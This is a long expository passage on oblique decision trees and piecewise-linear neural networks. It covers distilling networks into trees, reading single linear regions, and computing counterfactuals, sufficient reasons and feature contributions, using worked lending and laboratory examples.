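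Other work uses the equivalence in the opposite direction, to store a large tree compactly. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee use the fact that a ReLU network's linear function has constant weights within each region. A network whose output depends only on those weights therefore gives one fixed answer per region, as a tree does. They show that M units are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so 20 units can represent a tree with over a million leaves. The full paper, *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019), proves that every oblique tree also has an equivalent network of this kind. The network saves space when many branches share the same weights, because writing out the tree repeats those weights on every branch.

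### Reading one region

Understanding a particular case requires only the region that contains it. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduces OpenBox, a method that computes the exact linear function for that region. OpenBox runs the case through the network, records which linear piece of each unit's activation function applies (zero for a ReLU that is off), and multiplies the layers' weights together accordingly.

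Chu and colleagues contrast OpenBox with methods that train a simpler model to imitate a network or probe its answers to inputs near a given case. Those methods can't guarantee that the explanation matches what the network computes, and two nearly identical cases may get very different explanations. OpenBox gives every case in the same region the same weights, and those weights exactly match the network's computation.

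The guarantee holds only within the region, though. Suppose two applicants both earn 57, and one owes 23 while the other owes 24. The lender's network gives each of them a score of 11. For the first, units 1 and 2 are on and the score is exactly 2·income − debt − 80, so more debt lowers it. For the second, only unit 2 is on and the score is exactly income + debt − 70, so more debt raises it.

A full description of a region must include its borders as well as its linear function. Each ReLU adds one condition, so with 1,000 hidden units and 20 features, the borders can involve 20,000 weights, compared with 20 for the function inside. Linear programming can remove the redundant conditions, but there may still be far too many left to read.

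Chu and colleagues call a model interpretable if an explicit formula shows which features define its decisions, even if no one can understand the formula. But they also try to make the weights more meaningful by training networks with sparse or non-negative weights, and report that this improves interpretability considerably. Much the same restrictions help with a single oblique condition.

### Copying a policy into a smaller tree

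If the exact tree is too large, a smaller one can imitate the network approximately, a process called distillation. ORCAID, which Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, present, does this for control policies. These are networks that have learned by trial and error to choose actions, such as how hard a car should accelerate. The method has five steps:

1. **Collect examples.** Run the network on its task and group the situations it meets into clusters. Sample new situations near the cluster centres and record the network's action in each. The clusters prevent common situations from dominating the data.
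2. **Find a split.** Try hyperplanes through randomly chosen examples. For each, fit a separate linear function to the actions on either side and measure the error. If the best hyperplane still leaves too large an error, improve it with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the better ones.
3. **Shorten the leaves.** Each leaf has a linear function for every action. Remove features from it as long as the error hardly grows.
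4. **Merge regions.** Combine neighbouring leaves if one function fits both well enough, and simplify the conditions that define them.
5. **Correct mistakes.** Let the tree perform the task, find situations where its action differs greatly from the network's, add them to the examples and retrain.

The worked example uses Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It ends with two rules. If any of three conditions holds, the acceleration is 0.8·position + 0.4. Otherwise it is 0.6·position − 0.5·velocity − 0.9. Merging made the model shorter, but it also joined the first rule's conditions with "or", so the region that rule covers need not be convex.

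Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine tasks against single-feature trees and Cubist, which learns single-feature rules that each have their own linear function. They measured a model's size by counting its conditions and non-zero weights, including the weights in the leaves. For six of the tasks, the table shows each method's highest average reward as a share of the network's reward, with the size of the smallest model that reached it in brackets.

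| Task | ORCAID | Single-feature tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 100% (62) |
| Pendulum | 92% (59) | 93% (1,600) | 95% (250) |
| Inverted pendulum | 92% (13) | 92% (1,311) | 101% (4) |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103% (146) | 5% (200) | 69% (1,600) |
| Lunar Lander | 92% (625) | 39% (2,700) | 90% (1,416) |
| Half Cheetah | 84% (3,215) | 47% (4,600) | 86% (10,700) |

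ORCAID's models are much smaller than the single-feature trees, partly because ORCAID, like Cubist, can use a linear function in a leaf where an ordinary tree has a constant. Oblique conditions seem to help too, since Cubist also has linear functions but usually needs larger models than ORCAID.

There are exceptions. On the inverted pendulum, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, a single Cubist rule with four weights and no conditions did as well as the network. On Lunar Lander, RuleFit kept 85% of the reward with a size of 107, while ORCAID kept 72% with a size of 141 and needed a size of 316 to reach 90%. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 features and six actions, ORCAID's best model has over 3,000 weights and conditions, too many for anyone to read as a whole.

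Fidelity usually means how often the extracted rules produce the same output as the network. Because the actions here are continuous, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instead measure the average squared difference between the two. Cubist's closest copies had a lower error than ORCAID's on six of the nine tasks, though they were usually larger. A closer copy doesn't always perform better. When Cubist went from one rule to two on the inverted pendulum, its error fell from 0.017 to 0.012, but its reward dropped from 101% to 63% of the network's. Small differences in action can add up over time and move the pole into positions it would not reach under the network's control.

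The evidence on readability is weaker. Six language models rated the rules on 15 questions and mostly gave ORCAID's rules better ratings than those of the other methods. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a survey of people for later and say that the models' agreement with human judgments still needs to be established.

Their explanation of a simulated swimmer shows why human readers might struggle. The swimmer has three segments joined by two motors, and the model splits its states with one condition:

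0.2·(angle 1) + 0.7·(angle 2) + 0.2·(sideways speed) − 0.6·(upward speed) + 0.2·(turning speed of joint 1) > 0.4.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the two largest weights to interpret this condition as describing a folded swimmer with low upward speed that is pushing itself forward. They describe the torques, or turning forces, as positive when the condition holds and negative when it doesn't. But with every feature at 0, the condition fails and the printed formula for the first motor gives a torque of +0.4. Raising only the second angle to 1 makes the condition hold, and the torque becomes −2.2. The description may suit typical movements, but it isn't true everywhere in either region.

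The rules can be useful even if they are hard to read. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored some of them to cover the opposite posture, then made the network follow the new rules. For the swimmer, this improved the reward in 61% of trials, by up to 4.2%, which suggests that the network had not fully learned that its task is symmetrical.

### A bridge policy with one condition

A program can train an oblique tree directly instead of copying a network. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, do this for the upkeep of steel bridges. American inspectors record what share of a bridge's girders is in each of four condition states, from best to worst. Each year the policy uses these shares to choose among doing nothing, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation and replacement.

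The difficulty is that a tree's decisions jump from one branch to the other, while neural-network training needs gradual changes. Moayyedi and Yang therefore start with a soft tree, in which each node sends a case partly left and partly right. If z is the node's weighted sum plus its bias, the share going right is

1/(1 + e^(−z/T)),

where T is called the temperature. For z = 0.1, the share is 52% at a temperature of 1 and over 99.99% at 0.01. They lower the temperature during training, then "freeze" the tree so that each case goes entirely one way. In a test on artificial data, freezing a tree trained at a constant temperature of 1 reduced its accuracy from 90.4% to 83.1%. With gradual cooling, accuracy hardly changed, going from 91.9% to 91.8%.

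A penalty on the absolute weights makes many conditions unnecessary. The program then removes tests whose weights are all close to zero, branches that no case can reach, and tests that lead to the same action either way. For the bridges, this reduced a tree with 1,023 internal nodes to a single condition. If s1 and s2 are the shares of girders in the best and second-best states, the policy is

repair if 5.72·s1 − 0.663·s2 ≤ 3.88; otherwise do maintenance.

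In 1,000 simulated runs, this policy cost 3.5% more on average than a neural network with 4,745 parameters. In a second set of runs, it was about 10% cheaper than a policy based on a single reliability score and 25% cheaper than one based on the most common condition state. These costs depend on assumed prices and rates of decay, and Moayyedi and Yang caution against using the policy before bridge owners have checked those assumptions.

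Since s1 and s2 can't add up to more than 1, the threshold for s1 in this condition is always between 68% and 71%. The policy therefore amounts to "repair unless about 70% of the girders are in the best state", which is nearly a single-feature rule.

Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance may be enough when the best state is more common than the second-best, but this comparison is a poor guide to the formula, which gives the second-best share little weight. For example, a bridge with 60% of its girders in the best state and 10% in the second-best still gets a repair.

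Marton also trains trees directly by gradient descent, but allows only single-feature conditions, and says this avoids losing information when the trees control a task. Single-feature conditions would have suited the bridges, where one threshold on s1 comes close to the learned policy. They would suit the inverted double pendulum less well if the right action there depends on slanted boundaries, as the single-feature trees' poor results suggest.

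### Directions inside a network

Small trees are practical when the inputs are things like income, speed or the condition of girders. In an image classifier or a language model, a single input, such as one pixel, means little, so researchers look for meaning in the activations, the outputs of the network's internal units.

Individual units often respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A unit in GPT-2 Medium, a language model, responds to commas in lists and to adjectives such as "small" and "tired". A weighted sum of many units' activations sometimes corresponds to a single concept when no individual unit does. Researchers call such a sum a direction, because its weights point along a line in the space of activations.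 A rule that tests for the concept by comparing the sum with a threshold uses an oblique condition, with activations in place of features.

A network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two units can represent three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the weighted sum of the units along its direction is 1, and the sums for the other two are −½. A ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so a later layer receives only the first concept. If the first two concepts are present together, they interfere, and each one's sum drops to ½.

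A direction's meaning can also depend on the strength of the activations. If a later unit outputs max(0, a − 5), where a is an activation, it outputs 0 when a is 4 but 3 when a doubles to 8. Black and colleagues scaled up one layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, and the network classified the picture as a cheetah, although the direction of the activations had not changed.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes analysing linear regions as well as directions. The later layers compute a single linear function within each region, so a direction should keep its meaning when the activations are scaled, provided they stay in the same region. Experiments on image classifiers and language models suggest that a group of neighbouring regions can have a single meaning even where a direction has several, and that borders between regions are denser where the meaning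 changes.

Black and colleagues acknowledge that regions are much harder to reason about than directions. Their number grows exponentially with the number of units. In one layer of the image classifier, activations have 40,768 dimensions, and even a flat two-dimensional slice through them crosses many regions. Each region has a code that lists which later units are on, but a reader can't tell what the region means from a string of thousands of ones and zeros. Language models also contain parts that are not piecewise linear, such as smooth activation functions, and for these the borders are only approximate.

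Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to look for directions. They express activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, usually with a penalty or limit that keeps most of the other coefficients at zero. This shortens the sums, as it does for oblique conditions, but someone still has to work out what each direction represents.

Researchers usually name a direction by finding what the images or passages of text that activate it most strongly have in common. If they all show dog noses, the name "dog nose" lets a reader replace a sum over hundreds of units with an idea they already have, as with body-mass index. But the strongest examples show only one end of the scale. Metal poles may also activate the direction, though less strongly, and the name would then be as misleading as "closeness to the coast" was for the Californian housing rule.

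## How can a single decision be explained when the boundary is oblique?

An applicant who earns 40 and owes 20 scores 40 − 2·20 = 0 under the lender's slanted policy. Approval requires a score of 10, so the lender refuses the application. If the policy has only one condition, the lender could publish it. When there are many features or conditions, most applicants will want an explanation of their own case instead. They may want to know what would have to change, which facts determined the decision, or how much each fact counted against them.

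### Changes that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have led to a different decision. For this applicant, earning 10 more or owing 5 less would have been enough. A combination of smaller changes to both would also have worked, so a program that suggests only one option needs a way to compare the options.

One option is to choose the nearest point on the boundary, measured in a straight line. The shortest path to a hyperplane is perpendicular to it, which means changing each feature in proportion to its weight. The change in feature i is

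wi · shortfall / (sum of the squared weights).

The applicant's score is 10 too low, and the squared weights add up to 1² + 2² = 5. Income therefore rises by 1·10/5 = 2, and debt falls by 2·10/5 = 4. Someone who earns 42 and owes 16 scores exactly 10.

Recording the same features on different scales changes which point is nearest:

| How the lender records the features | Change in income (thousands) | Change in debt (thousands) |
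|---|---|---|
| Both in thousands | +2 | −4 |
| Each as a share of its range (income 0 to 100, debt 0 to 50) | +5 | −2.5 |
| Income in thousands, debt in full | just under +10 | −0.00002 |

All three rows describe the same applicant and the same policy. In the last row, the advice is to earn almost 10,000 more and repay 0.02.

Minimizing the sum of absolute changes instead of the straight-line distance tends to change fewer features. If both features are measured in thousands, the smallest total change that reaches the boundary is owing 5 less, with income unchanged. If each is measured as a share of its range, earning 10 more and owing 5 less are both changes of 0.1, as is any mixture of the two that just reaches the boundary, so the method doesn't single out one explanation.

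In *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021) advise users to weight each feature by its range and by how difficult a change seems. Judging that difficulty requires knowing something about the person. Someone with a fixed salary and some savings would find it easier to repay debt, while someone about to be promoted might prefer to wait for the extra income.

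When a rule has a single condition, the lender can describe every counterfactual at once instead of choosing one, by telling applicants that their extra income plus twice the debt they repay must total at least 10. Applicants can then work out which option is easiest for them.

### One optimisation per leaf

In an oblique tree, the approved cases can occupy several polyhedra, one for each approving leaf, and any of these could contain the nearest approved point. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's method finds the smallest change that reaches each of these leaves, then picks the smallest overall. Because the conditions within a leaf are all linear, minimising the sum of the absolute changes is a linear program, and minimising the squared straight-line distance is a quadratic program. Standard software solves both quickly. The answer is exact because the method checks every approving leaf.

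The lender's small network from the previous section makes a good example, since it is equivalent to an oblique tree with seven regions, five of which contain approved applicants. It also gives our applicant a score of 0. These are the shortest changes that reach approval in each region, with both features in thousands:

| Units that are on | Change in income | Change in debt | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
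| 1 | +4 | −8 | 8.9 |
| 1 and 2 | +13.3 | −3.3 | 13.7 |
| 2 | +12.5 | +7.5 | 14.6 |
| 2 and 3 | +12.5 | +7.5 | 14.6 |
| All | +50 | +20 | 53.9 |

The first row is the nearest counterfactual. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada suggest also offering the answers from the other leaves, to give people a range of options. Here these answers also show a flaw in the policy, because in three of the five regions the suggested change includes borrowing more.

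Single-feature trees don't need a solver. Each leaf is a box, so the program can treat each feature separately, leaving it alone if it is inside its interval and otherwise moving it to the nearer end. Under the two-part policy, "income ≥ 40 and debt ≤ 15", our applicant already earns enough and only has to reduce the debt to 15. The paper claims that for such trees, the absolute and squared distances always give the same answer. This is true within a leaf but not when comparing leaves. Changing one feature by 3 is a smaller move than changing two features by 2 each if we add up the changes (3 against 4), but a larger one if we add up their squares (9 against 8).

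The paper gives the running time as a few milliseconds per case, although its results for oblique trees range from 2 to 810 milliseconds. The breast cancer data took 2 to 4 milliseconds. The slowest were census data with many categorical features, such as occupation. A person can't be halfway between two occupations, so the program has to solve a mixed-integer problem, which is much harder in the worst case. Treating categories as fractions and then rounding sometimes gives a case that the tree still puts in the wrong class. Even 810 milliseconds is fast enough to try out different restrictions.

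Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's census example shows why people need such restrictions. The tree predicts that a 25-year-old man who left school after 11th grade earns less than $50,000 a year. Without restrictions, the nearest counterfactual changes his race, changes his native country from the United States to Peru and adds a capital loss of 1. When changes to race, sex and native country are ruled out, the nearest counterfactual gives him a vocational degree, a spouse in the armed forces and one hour less work per week. These changes would reverse the tree's prediction, but nothing suggests that working an hour less would raise his income. Similarly, under Setiono and Liu's heart disease rule, some patients' classification could change from positive to negative if they developed typical angina.

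The nearest counterfactual always lies on the edge of a region, so a small drop in income would undo it. The method can leave a safety margin by tightening every condition slightly, for example by requiring a score of 12 instead of 10.

Forests need a different approach because combining the leaves of many trees can produce too many regions to check one at a time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys methods that give the whole problem to an exact solver, including a formulation that handles oblique splits. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) adds a new formulation of this kind and compares several solvers on ten datasets. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) works out in advance which region with another label is nearest to each point, making answers fast enough for interactive use. This method requires the regions to be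 boxes, so it would not apply directly to oblique forests.

### Values that settle the decision

A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are. Whether a set is sufficient depends on the range each feature can take, for example 0 to 100 for income and 0 to 50 for debt.

For our applicant, neither the income of 40 nor the debt of 20 is a sufficient reason on its own, because the lender would approve someone who earned 40 and had no debt, or someone who owed 20 and earned 100. The only sufficient reason is therefore both values together, which repeats the application. Someone who earns 5 and owes 20 gets a more useful answer, because the income alone is sufficient. Even with no debt, the score would be only 5.

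If applicants are spread evenly over these ranges, about a third of those refused have a one-feature reason, because they earn less than 10 or owe more than 45. No approved applicant has a one-feature reason. Whether one feature is enough also depends on the ranges. A debt of 46 is sufficient for refusal if nobody earns more than 100, since 100 − 92 = 8, but not if incomes can reach 102.

For a linear model, a program can find the smallest sufficient reason by ranking the features. For a refused applicant, it calculates how much each feature could add to the score by moving to its most favourable value. It then fixes features at their current values, starting with the largest possible gain, until the rest together can't make up the shortfall. The applicant who earns 5 and owes 20 scores −35 and is 45 short. Income could add 95 and debt 40, so fixing income is enough. Our original applicant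 is only 10 short, and income could add 60 and debt 40, so the program has to fix both.

### How hard it is to compute an explanation

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer several such questions for different models whose features are all yes/no. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

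| Question | Single-feature trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of changes that reverses the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given set of values sufficient? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| How many cases with given values would the model approve? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

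No known method is fast in every case for the entries not marked "fast", and researchers generally believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Networks are never easier than the other two models, but neither trees nor linear models are easier than the other on every question. In a linear model, each feature affects the score separately, so a program can rank the features. In a tree, how useful it is to fix one feature depends on which others are already fixed, so a program may have to try many combinations.

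Counting the cases that reach a given total is hard for a linear model only if its weights have many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can tabulate how many cases reach each possible total. The points used in risk scores therefore make this counting easier, as well as making the scores easier to read.

These are worst-case results, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that the results measure how well people understand a model. A linear model with 500 features is "fast" in three of the four rows, but few people could make sense of it.

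Oblique trees combine linear conditions with branching. Every single-feature tree is also an oblique tree, so finding the smallest sufficient reason is at least as hard for oblique trees as for single-feature ones. But Carbonnel, Cooper and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Tractable Explaining of Multivariate Decision Trees*, show that a program can quickly find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed. The program starts with all the applicant's values and tries dropping them one at a time. For a refused applicant, it checks whether any approving leaf contains a case with the remaining values. If none does, those values are still sufficient, and the program leaves the dropped feature out.

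For the applicant who earns 5 and owes 20, the program first tries dropping income. Someone with the same debt and an income of 50 would be approved, so income has to stay. It then tries dropping debt. With an income of 5, approval would require a debt of −2.5 or less, which is impossible, so debt can be dropped.

The reason a program finds can depend on the order in which it tries to drop features. Suppose a model approves if 2·a + b + c ≥ 2, where a, b and c are yes/no features and an applicant has all three. If the program first tries to drop a, it ends with b and c, but if it starts with b and c, it ends with a alone. Neither reason contains an unnecessary feature, but one is twice as long as the other. For linear models, *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) shows how to list such reasons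 without a long wait between them.

The check is fast for oblique trees because it involves only linear conditions. Both branches of an oblique test are half-spaces, and fixing income at 5 means requiring it to be at least 5 and at most 5. Linear programming can quickly find out whether a set of such conditions has a solution. More generally, Carbonnel and colleagues show that explanations are easy to find if the tests, their opposites and the fixed values all belong to a family of conditions that a program can quickly check together.

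In *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees*, the longer version of this work, Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress that the result for oblique trees depends on every feature being a real number. Yes/no features can make the check extremely hard. If a, b and c are 1 for yes and 0 for no, the oblique condition a + b + (1 − c) ≥ 1 means "a or b or not c". Suppose a tree refuses only those who pass a long chain of such tests. Checking whether it approves everyone then means determining whether all the tests can hold at once. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

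A program could still use linear programming by treating yes/no features as if they could be fractions. It might then keep a feature it could have dropped, because it found an impossible "approved applicant" with a value of 0.5 for a yes/no feature. The reason would be longer than necessary but still correct. This is less serious than the problem with counterfactuals, where rounding can produce a change that doesn't work.

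Carbonnel and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that trees with combined tests don't need longer explanations than single-feature trees. The tests were logical combinations of up to two conditions, such as "fewer than three seats or low safety", rather than weighted sums. On 47 datasets, the trees with combined tests averaged 17 nodes and the single-feature trees 52. Their explanations averaged about 3.2 and 3.3 features, and their accuracy was similar, at 86% and 85%. Because Carbonnel and colleagues chose the maximum depths to make the explanations about equally long, the main finding is that combined tests made the trees much smaller. They didn't test whether the same is true of weighted sums, whose explanations may need every feature in the sum.

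### Reasons that nearly always hold

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers often criticise sufficient reasons as too strict, because one rare exception can force an explanation to include many more features. Subcaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give an extreme example with 1,000 yes/no features. The first has weight 1,000, each of the others has weight 1, and the threshold is 1,250. When every feature is "yes", any sufficient reason needs the first feature and 250 others. But if we fix only the first and choose the rest by coin flips, the model gives the same answer more than 99.9999% of the time.

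A single decision can be explained by the smallest set of feature values that guarantees it with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Calculating the exact probability is hard even for a linear model, but a program can estimate it from random cases. If a small deviation from the chosen probability is acceptable, a ranking method can find a smallest set for a linear model efficiently. For decision trees, even getting close to the smallest size is hard.

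Our applicant's income of 40 leads to refusal 70% of the time if debts are spread evenly from 0 to 50, because the lender refuses anyone with that income who owes more than 15. A debt of 20 leads to refusal 50% of the time if incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Income therefore looks like the better one-feature explanation. But these percentages depend on the assumed applicants as well as the policy. If people who earn 40 rarely owe more than 15, the lender approves most of them, and income explains very little.

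### How much each feature contributed

One can also divide the score among the features. A feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and a baseline value. The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. They don't depend on units, because if a change of units makes a weight smaller, it makes the difference larger by the same factor. They do depend on the baseline:

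| Baseline | Income | Debt | Score | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both features | 0 | 0 | 0 | +40 | −40 |
| Someone who just passed | 30 | 10 | 10 | +10 | −20 |
| A typical applicant | 50 | 15 | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| A typical approved applicant | 70 | 10 | 50 | −30 | −20 |

Our applicant's income was a point in their favour when compared with that of someone who just passed, but it was the main problem when compared with that of a typical approved applicant. Both statements are correct, so a lender that reports contributions should also report the baseline.

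A condition's contribution depends on the baseline it is measured from, which isn't always obvious. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) explains a loan's 8% interest rate with two yes/no conditions, a low debt ratio and a long credit history. The applicant's low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and their short credit history contributes +11. The paper codes "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, so the baseline is halfway between meeting and not meeting each condition. With codes of 1 and 0, the same formula starts from 14%, the rate for someone with neither a low debt ratio nor a long credit history. The low debt ratio then contributes −6 points and the short credit history contributes nothing.

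Koriche and colleagues' explanations have another advantage that doesn't depend on the baseline. A sufficient reason fixes each value separately, but a weighted sum allows features to compensate for each other. Our applicant's sufficient reason covers only people who earn exactly 40 and owe exactly 20. "Income minus twice the debt is 0" also covers those who earn 60 and owe 30. For a complicated model, such a sum is only an approximation, and finding the best one is extremely hard for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues therefore use a measure of error that is easier to minimise, the gap between the sum and the model's output. They compared their sums with those of LIME, a widely used program that fits a weighted sum to a model's outputs near one case. When other cases had the same total as the explained case, the model's outputs for them were closer to its output for that case with Koriche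 and colleagues' sums than with LIME's. However, LIME's sums sometimes matched the model's outputs more closely overall.

Contributions to one weighted sum also leave out the region's other conditions. Suppose the lender offers a subsidised loan to applicants who meet the slanted condition and earn at most 45. The contributions to the slanted condition stay the same, and they suggest that a higher income always helps. But raising our applicant's income by the 10 needed to meet that condition would put it over the limit. A counterfactual search takes both conditions into account and would find, for example, that the applicant could qualify by owing 5 less.

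In a tree or network, the weights can also differ between regions, as the weight on debt does in the lender's network.

### A box inside the region

A lender can explain a decision one feature at a time by reporting a box that fits inside the refusal region. For our applicant, it could say, "We refuse everyone who earns less than 45 and owes at least 17.5." This is true because everyone in that box scores below 45 − 35 = 10. It is more informative than the sufficient reason, which covers only people with exactly the same income and debt.

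Calculating such a box is easy even for a polyhedron with many faces. In a box, a weighted sum is lowest at the corner where each feature with a positive weight is at its minimum and each feature with a negative weight is at its maximum. A program only has to check that corner to keep the whole box on the correct side of a face, which gives one linear condition per face on the ends of the intervals.

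Many other boxes also contain our applicant and are correct, though, such as "income below 50 and debt at least 20". If incomes go up to 100 and debts up to 50, this is the largest such box, but it covers only half the area in which the lender refuses applicants. With more features, the share can be much smaller, as Fung and colleagues' guarantee for such boxes shows.

The statement is also easy to misread. An applicant who hears that the lender refuses everyone who earns less than 45 and owes at least 17.5 might conclude that an income of 45 is enough, but with a debt of 20, the applicant needs 50. A box inside the region gives conditions that guarantee the decision, but cases outside the box can get the same decision.

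Reporting a second box around the region helps with this. The laboratory's triangle of normal measurements fits in a square where x and y both run from 1 to 7. In the largest box inside the triangle, both run from about 2.33 to 5. The laboratory could call a pair normal if it is in the inner box and abnormal if it is outside the outer one, without calculating a weighted sum. For pairs in between, it would still need the three oblique conditions. This gap is large because the inner box covers only 44% of the triangle's area.

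### Which of two values is abnormal?

Suppose a patient's measurements are x = 6 and y = 6. The pair is abnormal because its total, 12, exceeds the limit of 10. If we hold x at 6, each of the three conditions becomes a limit on y, and together they require y to be between 2.67 and 4. If we hold y at 6, x has to be between 2.67 and 4. For any polyhedron, we can calculate an exact range for one feature once the others are fixed. We can also determine exactly whether a case belongs to the region, whether some of its values are sufficient for its classification when the others vary within stated ranges, and which change is smallest by a stated measure.

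But we can't tell from the triangle which of the two measurements is abnormal. Each value also occurs in some normal pairs, and lowering either one to 4 would make the pair normal. Similarly, either less debt or more income would be enough to change the decision for our applicant. To blame one feature, we need information that isn't in the region, such as how difficult each change would be or whom to compare the applicant with.
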